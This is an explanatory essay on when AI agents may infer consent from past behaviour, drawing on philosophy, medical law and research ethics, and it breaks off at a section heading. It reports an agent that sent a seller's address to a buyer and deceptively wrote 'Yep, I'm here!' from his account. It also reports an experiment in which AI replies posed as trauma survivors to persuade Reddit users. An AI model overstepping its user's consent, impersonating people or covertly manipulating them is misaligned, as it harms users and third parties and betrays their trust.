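# When AI agents may treat a person's past public behaviour as consent

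## What is inferred consent, and where do AI agents rely on it?

Inferred consent is a conclusion, drawn from a person's conduct rather than a statement of agreement, that the person has agreed to something. A host who refills the glass that a guest holds out has inferred consent, usually correctly. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a person with little supervision, now infer consent to more serious things, including the use of someone's personal data, face or voice and the making of deals in their name. Often the evidence is something the person did earlier for another reason, such as writing a public post or clicking through terms of service. Long before software agents existed, philosophers, doctors and privacy lawyers were arguing about when such evidence is good enough.

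### A keyboard sale in Toronto

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse, an agent Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Muse agreed a sale and sent the buyer Robb's address. Within a day, the buyer was outside Robb's home late at night, as Sataua reported in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (2026). When he arrived, Muse replied from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and knew nothing about it, and the buyer left without the keyboard.

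Early coverage could not settle whether Muse had ignored a limit or done what its settings allowed. Robb's screenshots were consistent with both, as Sood (2026) noted in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. Robb then reviewed the activity with Meta, and the second explanation turned out to be closer. According to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), Robb had given Muse his building's address as a pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" for Marketplace messages, which let Muse send replies without asking him each time. He learned that this permission covered a reply template containing the address. David Singleton, an executive at Meta Superintelligence Labs, said the company's review found "no breach of privacy controls." Robb did not dispute the setting, but he had thought Muse would ask again before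 accepting an offer or arranging a visit.

Singleton and Robb can both be right, because Singleton's finding concerns what the software permitted and Robb's complaint concerns what he had agreed to. Entering an address as a pickup location is decent evidence that a seller is willing for some buyer to have it at some point, since there is hardly any other reason to enter it. It is weaker evidence that a buyer may have it before the seller knows there is a sale. A standing permission to answer messages is very poor evidence that a stranger may come to the building that night. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, Arntz (2026) likewise describes a general risk that an agent may treat permission to reply automatically as permission to disclose sensitive information or to commit the user to a meeting.

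The model may not have made some of that inference itself. If the template already contained the address, whoever designed the permission had decided in advance that consent to replies included consent to disclosure. A clearer prompt would fix that part, and Robb says Meta intends to write one.

### Why agents have to infer

A chatbot stops after answering a prompt, whereas an agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop, so it can take one step, look at the result and choose the next, even while the user is doing something else. In an example from Winnipeg Free Press' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), a chatbot helps draft an email reply, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user would want to answer, and send it. Meta says its agent, Muse, can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate" for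 people.

An instruction such as "sell my keyboard" therefore involves many smaller acts, and the user has approved the goal but not each act. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues write in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) that a single instruction can set off long chains of interdependent sub-actions, and that each further step makes it harder to trace who was responsible. Their paper came out of a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. An agent that asked about every act would save nobody any work, but one that never asked would send more strangers to people's homes without their approval.

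Developers try to settle this with permission systems. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a separate program called Sentinel stands between Muse's model and the outside world. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Users can give read access without write access, and can limit a permission to a particular task or service. These controls are useful, but such a system can only compare an action with the permission on record. It can't determine whether the person who granted the permission had a home visit in mind, which was the whole dispute in Robb's case.

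### Four kinds of consent

The word "consent" covers several different things, and arguments about agents often slide from one to another.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Express consent | Permission stated in words, or by a deliberate act of agreement to a described use | A man asks to borrow a ladder and his neighbour answers "yes, until Sunday" |
| Inferred consent | A conclusion that a person has consented, drawn from conduct and not from an express statement | A guest holds out her glass as the host comes round with the wine |
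| Presumed consent | A rule that counts people as consenting unless they object | A school prints every pupil's photograph in the yearbook unless a parent writes to refuse |
| Hypothetical consent | What a person would agree to if asked, although nobody has asked | A man carries his neighbour's parcel in out of the rain, sure that she would want him to |

Inferring consent means claiming that a person did consent, and that claim can be wrong, as when a host mistakenly thinks a guest is accepting more wine. Presumed consent requires no evidence about the individual. For example, Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* warns that Meta uses people's interactions with the Muse agent to train its models by default. A default like this treats a user who found the setting and was happy with it the same as a user who never knew it was there.

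Hypothetical consent is consent that a person would have given if asked, but did not give. A woman who would gladly have lent her bicycle has still not lent it, and she may be annoyed to find it gone. The difference between hypothetical and actual consent matters for AI agents because they are built on models that are good at prediction. An agent may have very good reason to think that a person would say yes, and can then easily make the mistake of recording that the person did.

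Every consent also has a scope, meaning the uses, recipients, purposes and period that it covers. Veronica Rivera, who works on privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list." Permission screens tend to hide the difference between what an agent can do and what the person agreed to. A neighbour who has a house key to feed the cat for a week can enter every room, but the owner has not agreed to let them read the post or come back a month later.

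A new use is one that differs in purpose, recipient, form or scale from the one the person had in mind. If the neighbour lets a prospective tenant in to look round the flat, the purpose and the recipient have both changed. If someone turns a sound recording into a synthetic voice, the form has changed. A change of scale is the easiest to overlook, because collecting ten years of a stranger's posts repeats the same act as reading one, but a reader can learn things from the collection that no single post reveals. Almost every repeat of an action is new in some trivial respect, so an agent has to judge whether the person would have cared about the difference.

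Mistakes about the scope of consent are hard to undo when they expose information. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told Sataua that a user can withdraw an agent's access later, but there is "no taking back" the data it has already seen. Likewise, a user can't take back an address once a buyer has read it.

### The user and the affected person

In the keyboard sale, Robb was both the user, the person the agent worked for, and the affected person, the one whose consent was in question. This situation is easier because the agent could have reached him with a single message, and he could correct it when things went wrong. He told Muse not to agree to any future pickup without checking with him first.

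The user of an AI agent is often not the person affected by what it does. In July 2026 Meta released a feature that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into AI-generated images. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), critics asked whether people should have to opt out of such uses or whether companies should get their agreement first. The user's wish to make an image is not evidence that the account holder consents, and the account holder may never have opened the tool. Personal assistants raise the same problem less visibly, because an agent with access to someone's inbox can also read what friends and colleagues wrote there, and those people have no settings page where they can object.

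The Instagram feature and the keyboard sale rely on different evidence of consent. The Instagram feature uses a post that the person chose to make public, while the keyboard sale uses a permission that Robb gave once and that the software applied to later messages. The remaining kind of evidence is accepted terms and settings that a person has left unchanged. For example, a company may point to its terms of service as proof that its customers agreed to some use of their data. People post to have readers and accept terms to get an account, and Robb clicked "Allow Always" to avoid some haggling. Inferring consent to anything beyond these purposes needs an argument, and the argument is different in each case.

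### Uses that need no consent

Many uses of information about people are permissible without their consent. A reporter may quote a mayor's speech even if the mayor would prefer otherwise. A bank hands over records when a court orders it to. An online shop checks new orders against old ones for signs of fraud, and customers would have little standing to veto this. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists six legal grounds for using personal data, and consent is only one of them. The others include a legal duty and a legitimate interest that the person's own interests and rights do not outweigh. Journalism has its own exemptions, and using health data requires a further justification in addition to one of the six grounds.

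An agent can therefore find that an action is allowed but not consented to, or the reverse. Consent to an action that isn't allowed is less familiar, but the keyboard sale comes close to an example. If Robb had approved the message "Yep, I'm here!" in advance, it would still have deceived the buyer.

The distinction matters even when the action goes ahead either way, for two practical reasons. First, people can usually withdraw consent but cannot withdraw from a court order, so an agent that acts under a court order but tells someone "you agreed to this" misinforms her about what she did and what she can now stop. Second, an incorrect record of consent can mislead other agents. Suppose an agent properly quotes a public speech but logs the speaker as having consented. The next agent to consult the log finds what looks like a past decision, and may rely on it for something that does need consent.

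Organisations have their own legal reason to keep the two apart. Under the GDPR, as Jenkins and colleagues point out, those who control personal data must be able to show that they handle it lawfully, which is difficult if they do not know which legal ground they relied on. Agents complicate this because several parties may have contributed to the decision. In the keyboard sale, the user clicked a button, a company decided what the button covered, and a model did the bargaining.

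### Ana and four requests

An invented case makes it possible to hold the evidence steady while the use changes. Ana has diabetes and posts about it publicly. Recordings of talks she has given are online for anyone to hear. She accepted the terms of the platform where she posts. She also has an agent of her own, and she once let it give her phone number to a restaurant when it booked her a table. Four requests follow, each to an AI agent:

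1. A newsletter editor asks an agent to quote one of Ana's posts.
2. An insurer asks an agent to build a health profile of Ana from everything she has posted.
3. An advertising agency asks an agent to clone Ana's voice from her talks for an advert.
4. Ana asks her own agent to book a table at a second restaurant, which wants a phone number.

Ana is the affected person in all four, but only in the last is she also the user.

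The quotation changes the least about Ana's post, because it keeps her words as she wrote them and brings them to more readers of roughly the sort she was writing for. It may also be allowed without her consent, since journalists routinely quote and comment on public statements. An agent that quotes her on that basis should not record that she agreed.

The insurer uses the same posts for a different purpose, which is to decide whether to insure Ana and at what price. Its interests are opposed to hers, and the information involved has grown from a single post to a medical history. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it came from, so these changes are a reason for suspicion even though every item was public. The insurer might point to the platform's terms or claim a legitimate interest, but a legitimate interest would not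 show that Ana had consented to anything.

The voice clone changes the form of what Ana shared. She agreed to let people hear what she said in those talks, but the clone would use her voice to praise a product she may dislike, in words she never said.

The second restaurant looks trivial by comparison, and Ana's past decision seems to count most here because the purpose and the kind of recipient are the same and she wants the table herself. But she approved only one restaurant, and nobody has asked her about restaurants in general. A rule covering them all would amount to "Allow Always". Her agent could ask her, but that would interrupt her and might lose her the table.

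No one has asked Ana for her consent in any of the four cases. Whether she could still have given it depends partly on whether consent is a state of mind or an act of communication, and philosophers disagree about that.

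## Can a person consent by conduct alone?

People often consent without saying so. Nodding or opening a door can be enough, and courts have had to decide which gestures count as agreeing to medical treatment. Philosophers mostly accept such examples but disagree about whether the gesture itself gives permission or only lets others know about permission the person has already given in her own mind. The difference matters little in practice when the gesture is sincere. It matters more when a person has done nothing that anyone would recognise as agreeing, or has done something that only looks like agreement.

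### Three accounts of consent

On the mental-state account, a person consents when she decides to waive her claim against what someone else wants to do. Any sign she gives is just evidence of that decision. On the communicative account, consent is an act, much like promising, so she has to do something meant to tell the other person he has her permission. Hybrid accounts require both the decision and the communication. None of these accounts requires enthusiasm. *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, by Bolinger, points out that a host can permit someone he dislikes to attend his party while hoping the man stays at home.

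The accounts differ when a person is willing but has signalled nothing, or signals without being willing. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot reach him, does not want him to become a thief, and silently decides to let him have the money. In Bolinger's example, a woman tells her flatmate to feel free to borrow her car for the weekend and that the key is on the hook, but she isn't really thinking about it and doesn't mean to give permission.

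| Account | The silent parent | The careless car owner |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state | Consents | Does not consent, though the flatmate may be blameless |
| Communicative | Does not consent | Does not consent if the words slipped out; does if she meant him to take them as permission, however insincerely |
| Hybrid | Does not consent | Does not consent |

Victor Tadros defends the communicative view that the parent has not consented. He argues that consenting means setting out to change what another person may treat as an option, and that nobody can set out to do that without at least trying to communicate. Renzo replies that people have good reason to want the power to consent even when they cannot communicate, because it lets someone like the parent avoid becoming the victim of a theft. But he calls the parent's consent "defective". The son would have taken the money whatever the parent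 had decided, and the son may still owe an apology.

Bolinger is more concerned with the people who rely on consent. Suppose Arnold wants an optional operation and Beth is the surgeon. If consent depends on Arnold's inner state, his signature is only evidence of it. Beth may wrong him however careful she is, so she may reasonably decline, and Arnold goes without the operation he wanted. Bolinger concludes that a clear signal must be enough for consent even when the person did not intend it, so on her view the car owner did consent. To keep people from consenting by accident, she adds two tests. It must be public knowledge in the community that the behaviour signals consent to the act in question, and people must be able to avoid the behaviour without undue difficulty.

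These tests make it hard to treat ordinary conduct as consent. Ana's recorded talks fail both tests as a signal that an advertising agency may clone her voice. Audiences do not take a public talk to mean that, and Ana could avoid sending such a signal only by giving up public speaking. The mental-state account allows for silent consent, but it does not help the agency either. Ana could be said to have consented if she had heard about the plan and privately decided to allow it. But she has never heard of it, and being the sort of person who might agree is different from having decided.

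### When silence counts

Tacit consent is the philosophical term for consent that a person gives through silence or conduct. It is the person's own act, whereas inferred consent is an observer's conclusion. Most of the theory comes from a debate about government. John Locke held that people tacitly consent to a state's authority by living in its territory or even travelling on its roads. A. John Simmons, a critic of this view, set out the conditions that tacit consent would have to meet.

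His example is a board meeting. The chairman announces that next week's compulsory meeting will be on Tuesday at eight instead of the usual Thursday, and asks, "Any objections?" Nobody speaks, and Simmons holds that the members have consented. The summary *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation* lists the five conditions he set in 1976:

1. It is perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person knows this.
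2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person knows when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

If the chairman required objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, silence would mean nothing.

David Hume had already argued against Locke in the eighteenth century that staying in a country doesn't show consent when leaving is too hard. In *Of the Original Contract*, he wrote that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. He compared this to claiming that a man accepts a captain's authority by staying on a ship, when he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. Hume also objected that implied consent is possible only where a man "imagines, that the matter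 depends on his choice", and people born under a government generally think they owe it obedience anyway. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who knows a country's laws before settling there. Making it easy to object addresses the difficulty of refusing but not the problem of belief, because someone who doesn't know that her silence will count as consent has no reason to object.

Some conduct falls short of these conditions but still seems to imply consent. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, separates "signs of consent" from acts that merely "imply consent". An act may show that a person would have consented if asked. It may be pointless unless she is ready to consent, like a long speech about how foolish it would be to refuse. Or it may bind her as though she had consented, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions.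 Simmons counts none of these as consent. He thinks Locke's road users might owe the state something out of fairness or gratitude, but that obligation wouldn't rest on consent. A defender of Locke can make a weaker claim. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable but rebuttable presumption that actual consent exists. Conduct is then a kind of evidence of consent, and the person can correct the presumption.

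Simmons also thought it absurd that anyone could consent unintentionally. In *Unintentional Consent*, Edward tests this with a board member who daydreams through the chairman's announcement. Her colleagues could naturally tell her afterwards that she had her chance to object and now has to come. Edward suggests that to consent, she need only be responsible for giving the sign, and she is, since she could have listened. I find this persuasive for board members, who are there to follow the meeting.

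Ana is in a different position, because she has no duty to listen out for proposals from advertisers.

### How far a consent reaches

A person can consent without acting for the sake of giving permission. *Joseph Raz's criticisms of Simmons' definition of consent* recounts Raz's example of a visitor who enters a park after learning that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. She goes in to enjoy herself, with no thought of taking on duties. For Raz, consent depends on what people believe their behaviour will do to others' rights and duties, and on whether they expect onlookers to understand it that way. Matt Robb, the seller in Toronto, clicked "Allow Always" to avoid haggling, but he knew that the button let Muse answer buyers, so he consented to the answers. Whether he also consented to a visit depends on the scope of that consent.

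Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates the problem with a summer house. The owner tells a friend that he may stay there while she is away. May he bring his partner, or his dog? Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, denies that the answer depends on either what she intended to allow or what she managed to communicate. Suppose she says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that he has a golden retriever, when he has a Labrador. She never intended to admit a Labrador, but he may surely bring it, even if she privately wanted to keep Labradors out.

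Dougherty argues that the scope of consent depends on evidence. When an owner gives a friend permission, an act falls within her consent if the reliable evidence available to him sufficiently supports the conclusion that she meant to allow it, and if the evidence he has a duty to gather does too. Evidence is reliable only if both of them must reasonably accept that it bears on what she meant to allow. It can include conventions, their past dealings and what he knows of her tastes. He needs more evidence when a misunderstanding would do more harm, and he can often get it by asking her.

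By this test, the late-night visit fell outside Robb's consent even though Meta's controls allowed it. One message to Robb would have revealed that he had not agreed to a visit that night, and a stranger at the door is serious enough that sending it was a duty.

Woodard finds Dougherty's theory unstable because it holds that nobody can consent by accident but allows consent to cover things the person never meant to permit. She also doubts that it gives people enough guidance. They would have to weigh conventions, personal history and the burden of investigating, and the two sides of a dispute will probably disagree about what is reasonable. That is a weakness in a rule for settling disputes afterwards. It is less of a problem beforehand if the person can be reached, because evidence that is hard to interpret is a good reason to ask them.

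### When hypothetical consent matters

An unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion cannot be asked for consent, but she would agree if she were awake. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) considers two reasons to think that this fact about her is morally irrelevant. The first is that the power to consent has an effect only when it is exercised, and she has not exercised hers. The second is that her hypothetical consent seems to add nothing to the case for treating her. She would agree because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, and those reasons already seem to justify the transfusion.

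Enoch answers the second objection with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water, and a biologist may need to know only that it is soluble. Likewise, the patient might agree out of fear of death, love of life or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The fact that she would agree may be what makes the transfusion permissible, whichever of these is her reason.

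Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused treatment. One is a Christian Scientist whose faith, in his example, forbids transfusions, and the other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks that doctors may treat the patient who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling, because her faith is central to who she is, while the other patient may regard his fear as something to overcome. So even where hypothetical consent matters, doctors also need to know why a patient would refuse. A model trained on people's past answers could predict both refusals equally well without distinguishing a conviction from a phobia.

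Enoch explains this by separating two concerns within autonomy. Non-alienation is the concern that a person's life should fit her deep commitments, and sovereignty is the concern that certain decisions should be hers to make. When Enoch asks for the salt and his daughter withholds it for his health, she threatens none of his deep commitments but overrides a decision that belongs to him. Hypothetical consent can serve non-alienation by showing that a treatment fits what a patient cares about, but it cannot serve sovereignty, because the patient has not decided anything. He argues that this is why nobody can justify sex by saying that the other person would have agreed.

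### Why a correct prediction is still not consent

Renzo imagines a device that detects desires without error. If it shows that a woman wants you to borrow her car, you would still have to wait, since she might decide not to let you. But suppose the device lights up only when she actually waives her claim. Renzo thinks you could then take the car, even if she has not tried to tell you anything. The light would have stayed off if she had decided otherwise.

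An inference from someone's character or history does not depend on what that person actually decides. In a case that Renzo takes from Mollie Gerver, a hurricane threatens a porch while its owner is abroad, and his neighbour Katya infers that he would want her to come onto his property and reinforce it. She would have drawn the same inference if he had decided on a whim to keep everyone out. Renzo says the same about inferring consent from a person's earlier decisions in similar circumstances. He rejects such inferences as a basis for consent even on the supposition that they would be more accurate in the long run than reading signs. He argues that respecting people's autonomy means responding to the decision each of them makes, even an unpredictable one. Katya may well be right to save the porch, but she should not say that the owner consented.

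Suppose an agent acts without asking whenever it estimates a 95 per cent chance that the person would agree, and its estimates are accurate. In a thousand such actions, about fifty people would have refused, and the agent cannot tell which fifty. The other 950 would have agreed, but they lost the chance to ask what the use was for, to set a condition or a price, or to do someone a favour. Renzo notes that lending a friend a car can strengthen the friendship even if the friend never drives it.

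Some people care about being asked, even when they would say yes. Enoch mentions Japa Pallikkathayil's example of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your borrowing it without asking. You would be right to predict that he would say yes, but he would still have good reason to complain if you acted on that prediction.

But what a person loses by not being asked is sometimes trivial. Dougherty gave Enoch the example of a passenger asleep on a train at the last stop, whom another traveller wakes with a gentle touch. Hardly anyone would object, and asking first would wake her anyway. Enoch allows that her hypothetical consent may serve only as evidence in such cases. The example is a good reason to reject the view that acting on a prediction is always wrong, but it shows only that the touch was permissible without the passenger's consent. It also depends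 on someone judging correctly that the loss is trivial. Whoever borrowed the colleague's book probably thought that loss was trivial, and the person making the judgement is usually the one who wants to act.

Ana's second restaurant booking is closer to the train example than to the book example, since she wants the table and a restaurant can do little harm with a phone number. Her agent might reasonably give the restaurant her number if it couldn't reach her and was about to lose the table. It should then record that it expected her to agree, not that she agreed. If she had once told it to give her number to any restaurant it books, that instruction would cover the second booking, and the agent would not need to predict whether she would agree.

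### Reasonable mistakes

Someone can also have excellent evidence that a person consented and still be wrong. In Bolinger's example, a nurse hands a doctor what looks like a patient's signed consent form and says that he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient neither signed nor agreed. If the doctor operates, her good evidence makes her blameless, but she still violates the patient's rights and owes compensation, because only the patient can waive those rights.

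Bolinger's car owner has a weaker complaint than this patient because she caused the mistake herself. She said something that everyone understands as permission, and she could easily have avoided saying it. When the affected person has done nothing like this, Bolinger thinks whoever made the mistake should bear the burden, however rational the mistake was. Otherwise the person whose rights were violated would bear it, often while the other party kept the benefit. A mistaken prediction from someone's past behaviour will usually be like the doctor's mistake, since the behaviour was never a signal of consent to the new use.

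The excuse also has limits. Bolinger holds that a person must get better evidence if it is easy to get and a mistake would mainly harm the other person. For example, friendliness and apparent flirting are some evidence that someone would welcome intimacy, but nobody may rely on them when asking is so easy.

Woodard thinks that misleading evidence of consent can arguably justify an action and not merely excuse it, which would help the doctor's case. But the justification would last only as long as the evidence did, so a doctor who learns of the mix-up on the way to the operating theatre has to cancel the operation.

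## What do medicine and research ethics say about reusing consent?

Philosophers still disagree about consent, but doctors and researchers need it every day. Courts and regulators have therefore roughly settled what a person must know before her agreement counts, what it covers and when someone may proceed without it. Many of the hardest cases concern reuse. A blood sample or hospital record often turns out to be useful for something nobody mentioned when the patient provided it, much as a public post does.

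### What makes consent informed

Bioethicists usually divide informed consent into five elements, and the insurer that wants to build a health profile from Ana's posts has hardly any of them.

| Element | What it requires | Ana and the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Someone tells the person what the act is for and what it might cost her | Nobody has told Ana about the profile |
| Understanding | She grasps what she has heard | She has heard nothing |
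| Voluntariness | She decides without coercion or undue pressure | She posted freely, but the profile was not what she was deciding about |
| Capacity | She is able to make a decision of this kind | Yes |
| Authorisation | She actually gives permission for the act | No |

Disclosure and understanding are separate because a doctor can list every risk to a patient who understands none of them. Authorisation is separate from the rest because a patient can be fully informed, feel no pressure and still not have said yes.

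The Common Rule, a set of US regulations for research on people that federal agencies conduct or support, requires researchers to explain a study's purpose, length, procedures and foreseeable risks (Code of Federal Regulations, *45 CFR Part 46*, 2021). They must also tell people that they can refuse or leave without penalty. The explanation has to open with the facts most likely to help someone decide, and it can't just list isolated facts. Consent forms also can't contain language in which participants appear to give up legal rights. Many terms of service would not meet that condition.

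### An arm and an ear

Patients agree to most minor procedures without signing a form. In the late nineteenth century, Mary O'Brien sailed from Ireland to Boston. Emigrants arriving there without proof of protection against smallpox faced quarantine or vaccination by the port physician. The ship's surgeon offered to vaccinate passengers and certify them. O'Brien joined about 200 women and watched him examine their arms one by one. When her turn came, she told him she had already had the vaccine and it had left no mark. He replied that she should have it again, and she held up her arm. She later sued the shipping company for assault.

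In *O'Brien v. Cunard S.S. Co* (1891), Knowlton wrote for the Massachusetts court that the ship's surgeon who vaccinated O'Brien could go only by her "overt acts and the manifestations of her feelings". Notices about the vaccinations were posted around the ship in several languages, none of the women objected, and O'Brien used her vaccination certificate at quarantine. Her behaviour justified the surgeon in vaccinating her, whatever she privately felt. The case doesn't decide between the mental-state and communicative accounts of consent, since a surgeon may be justified in relying on a sign that turns out to be misleading.

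An ethics committee today would probably worry about the case, because O'Brien's remark about her earlier vaccination sounds like the start of an objection and the prospect of quarantine put pressure on her. But the evidence of consent was unusually direct. She had just watched the procedure, she offered her arm to the man about to perform it, and she could have lowered her arm. Public posts and old permissions are much less closely connected to the act they supposedly permit.

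Anna Mohr, a patient in St. Paul, agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, her surgeon examined her left ear thoroughly for the first time, found it in worse condition and operated on that one instead. He operated skilfully, but Mohr claimed that the operation greatly impaired her hearing. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a patient authorises a surgeon to operate "to the extent of the consent given, but no further". The surgeon's good faith and any benefit to Mohr could reduce the damages, but could not make an unauthorised operation lawful.

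The surgeon reasoned that Mohr wanted treatment for her ears and that the left one needed it more. An agent reasons the same way when it takes a step the user never mentioned because the step serves the user's goal. The agent may be right about the goal and still exceed its permission.

The surgeon also pointed out that Mohr's family doctor had been in the room, had heard the new plan and had not objected. Brown rejected this argument because Mohr had asked the doctor to come out of fear of the anaesthetic, and there was no evidence that the doctor had authority to change the operation. The court left it to a jury to decide whether she had consented in some other way.

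Brown allowed exceptions for emergencies. A doctor may treat an unconscious, badly injured person who needs prompt care to save life or limb. A surgeon may also extend an operation if they discover an unexpected condition that would endanger the patient's life or health. Brown wrote that the injured person's consent "would be implied", but an unconscious patient has done nothing from which anyone could infer consent. The law presumes it because waiting could do grave harm. Mohr's left ear did not clearly fit either exception. She had noticed no particular trouble with it. The surgeon found the disease in a separate examination, not during the operation she had agreed to, and he could have waited until she woke to ask for her consent.

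### Blood given for diabetes research

In 1990, researchers from Arizona State University began collecting blood from the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon with a high rate of diabetes. Tribe members understood that they were helping with diabetes research, but the consent form covered research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migrations of the tribe's ancestors. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai's account that they originated in the canyon.

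The tribe found out in 2003, when one of its members attended a doctoral student's presentation at the university. Lawsuits followed, and in 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the remaining blood.

The migration research is easier to judge because migration is not a disorder, so even the wording of the consent form didn't cover it. The researchers have a better argument for the schizophrenia research, since schizophrenia is a disorder. But the form was only part of the evidence of what the donors had agreed to. On Dougherty's account of scope, what donors had heard about diabetes when they gave blood also counts, and the people collecting the blood were in a position to know what the donors had heard. Asking them again would have been a small burden compared with what the tribe stood to lose.

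Removing names would not have prevented all of the harm, because a finding about where the Havasupai came from affects all of them, including those who never gave blood.

### Reuse under the Common Rule

Secondary research uses information or samples collected for another purpose. The Common Rule gives researchers several ways to do this without getting new informed consent from each person.

One is broad consent, in which a person agrees in advance to certain types of future research. Researchers must describe those types specifically enough that a reasonable person would expect her consent to permit the research that follows. They must also tell the participant what information they might use, what kinds of institution might use it and for how long, although the period can be indefinite. Unless they intend to give her details of each study, they must warn her that they won't, and that she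 might have refused some of the studies. When a researcher relies on the Common Rule's exemption for such work, a review board also checks that the new study falls within what the participant agreed to. The Havasupai form would have fallen well short of these standards.

If someone refuses broad consent, the board cannot waive the consent requirement for storage or secondary use of that material. This protects people who refuse, but it also gives an institution a reason not to ask, since the board could still grant a waiver for someone who was never asked.

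Under the Common Rule, researchers do not need consent for secondary research on identifiable information that is publicly available. Another exemption applies when researchers record information in a form that does not readily identify anyone, and do not contact the people concerned or try to re-identify them.

These exemptions can leave people feeling wronged. A British team analysed and anonymised posts from r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum, to study how people experience the diagnosis. The team had ethical approval but had not asked the forum's moderators for permission, as its rules required. After complaints, the team retracted its paper, as Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* recounts. The moderators then offered a tag that let users opt out of research. Nobody used it, perhaps because few people minded or few noticed, and the moderators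 removed it.

Where no exemption applies, an institutional review board, the committee that reviews research at a US institution, can waive consent. It has to find and document all of the following:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
3. If the research uses identifiable information, researchers could not practicably do it with information that identifies nobody.
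4. The waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, people will receive relevant information afterwards.

Coffin (2025), in *Ethical Considerations for the Use of Social Media*, notes that social media research may meet the technical criteria for a consent waiver even though users expect their content to stay where they posted it. She warns against mistaking people's habit of disclosing a lot online for informed consent to research.

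### Facebook's data policy

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people, showing some fewer positive posts from friends and others fewer negative ones. The company wanted to know whether this would change the emotional tone of users' own posts, and it did, very slightly. When a Facebook researcher and two academic co-authors published the results in 2014, they treated users' acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent.

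Accepting the policy was a deliberate act, so it is a better basis for claiming consent than public posting. But few people read such policies, and a user who had read this one would not have learned of an experiment on her emotions. The policy did not mention research as a use of personal data until May 2012, four months after the experiment. At most, users had agreed to let Facebook use their data to run and improve its service. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, so it may not have needed informed consent, but that does not show that users gave it.

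### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it, and a poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The researchers wanted to see how many deltas language models could win. They did not tell the users or moderators that they were running an experiment.

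A draft abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, sets out the design. The system assigned each suitable post at random to one of three conditions:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalisation:** another model first analysed the poster's last 100 posts and comments to infer gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
- **Community aligned:** the replies came from a model that the team had trained on comments that had won deltas in the past.

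The system drafted sixteen replies to each post, and a judge model chose one through a knockout tournament. A semi-automated account posted the chosen reply after a delay of ten minutes to three hours.

By the time of the draft, the team had commented on 1,061 posts, but it excluded those that had since disappeared from the forum, leaving 478. Personalised replies won a delta 18 per cent of the time, generic replies 17 per cent and community-aligned replies 9 per cent, against about 3 per cent for human commenters. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 137 deltas from 1,783 comments for the whole experiment, or about 8 per cent. That is well above the human rate but far below the best figures in the draft, perhaps because the draft left out deleted posts.

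Many of the replies also misrepresented who wrote them. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 archived comments and found that 43 per cent claimed a personal identity or experience to gain authority. One account posed as a male survivor of sexual assault and another as a trauma counsellor.

According to the draft, the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the committee had also attached non-binding advice. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that, according to a university spokesperson, the committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging". It had advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The moderators also complained that the researchers had moved towards personalisation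 without a new review, according to The Decoder. If so, the team treated the committee's approval as covering more than it did, much as Mohr's surgeon treated her consent.

### The researchers' defence

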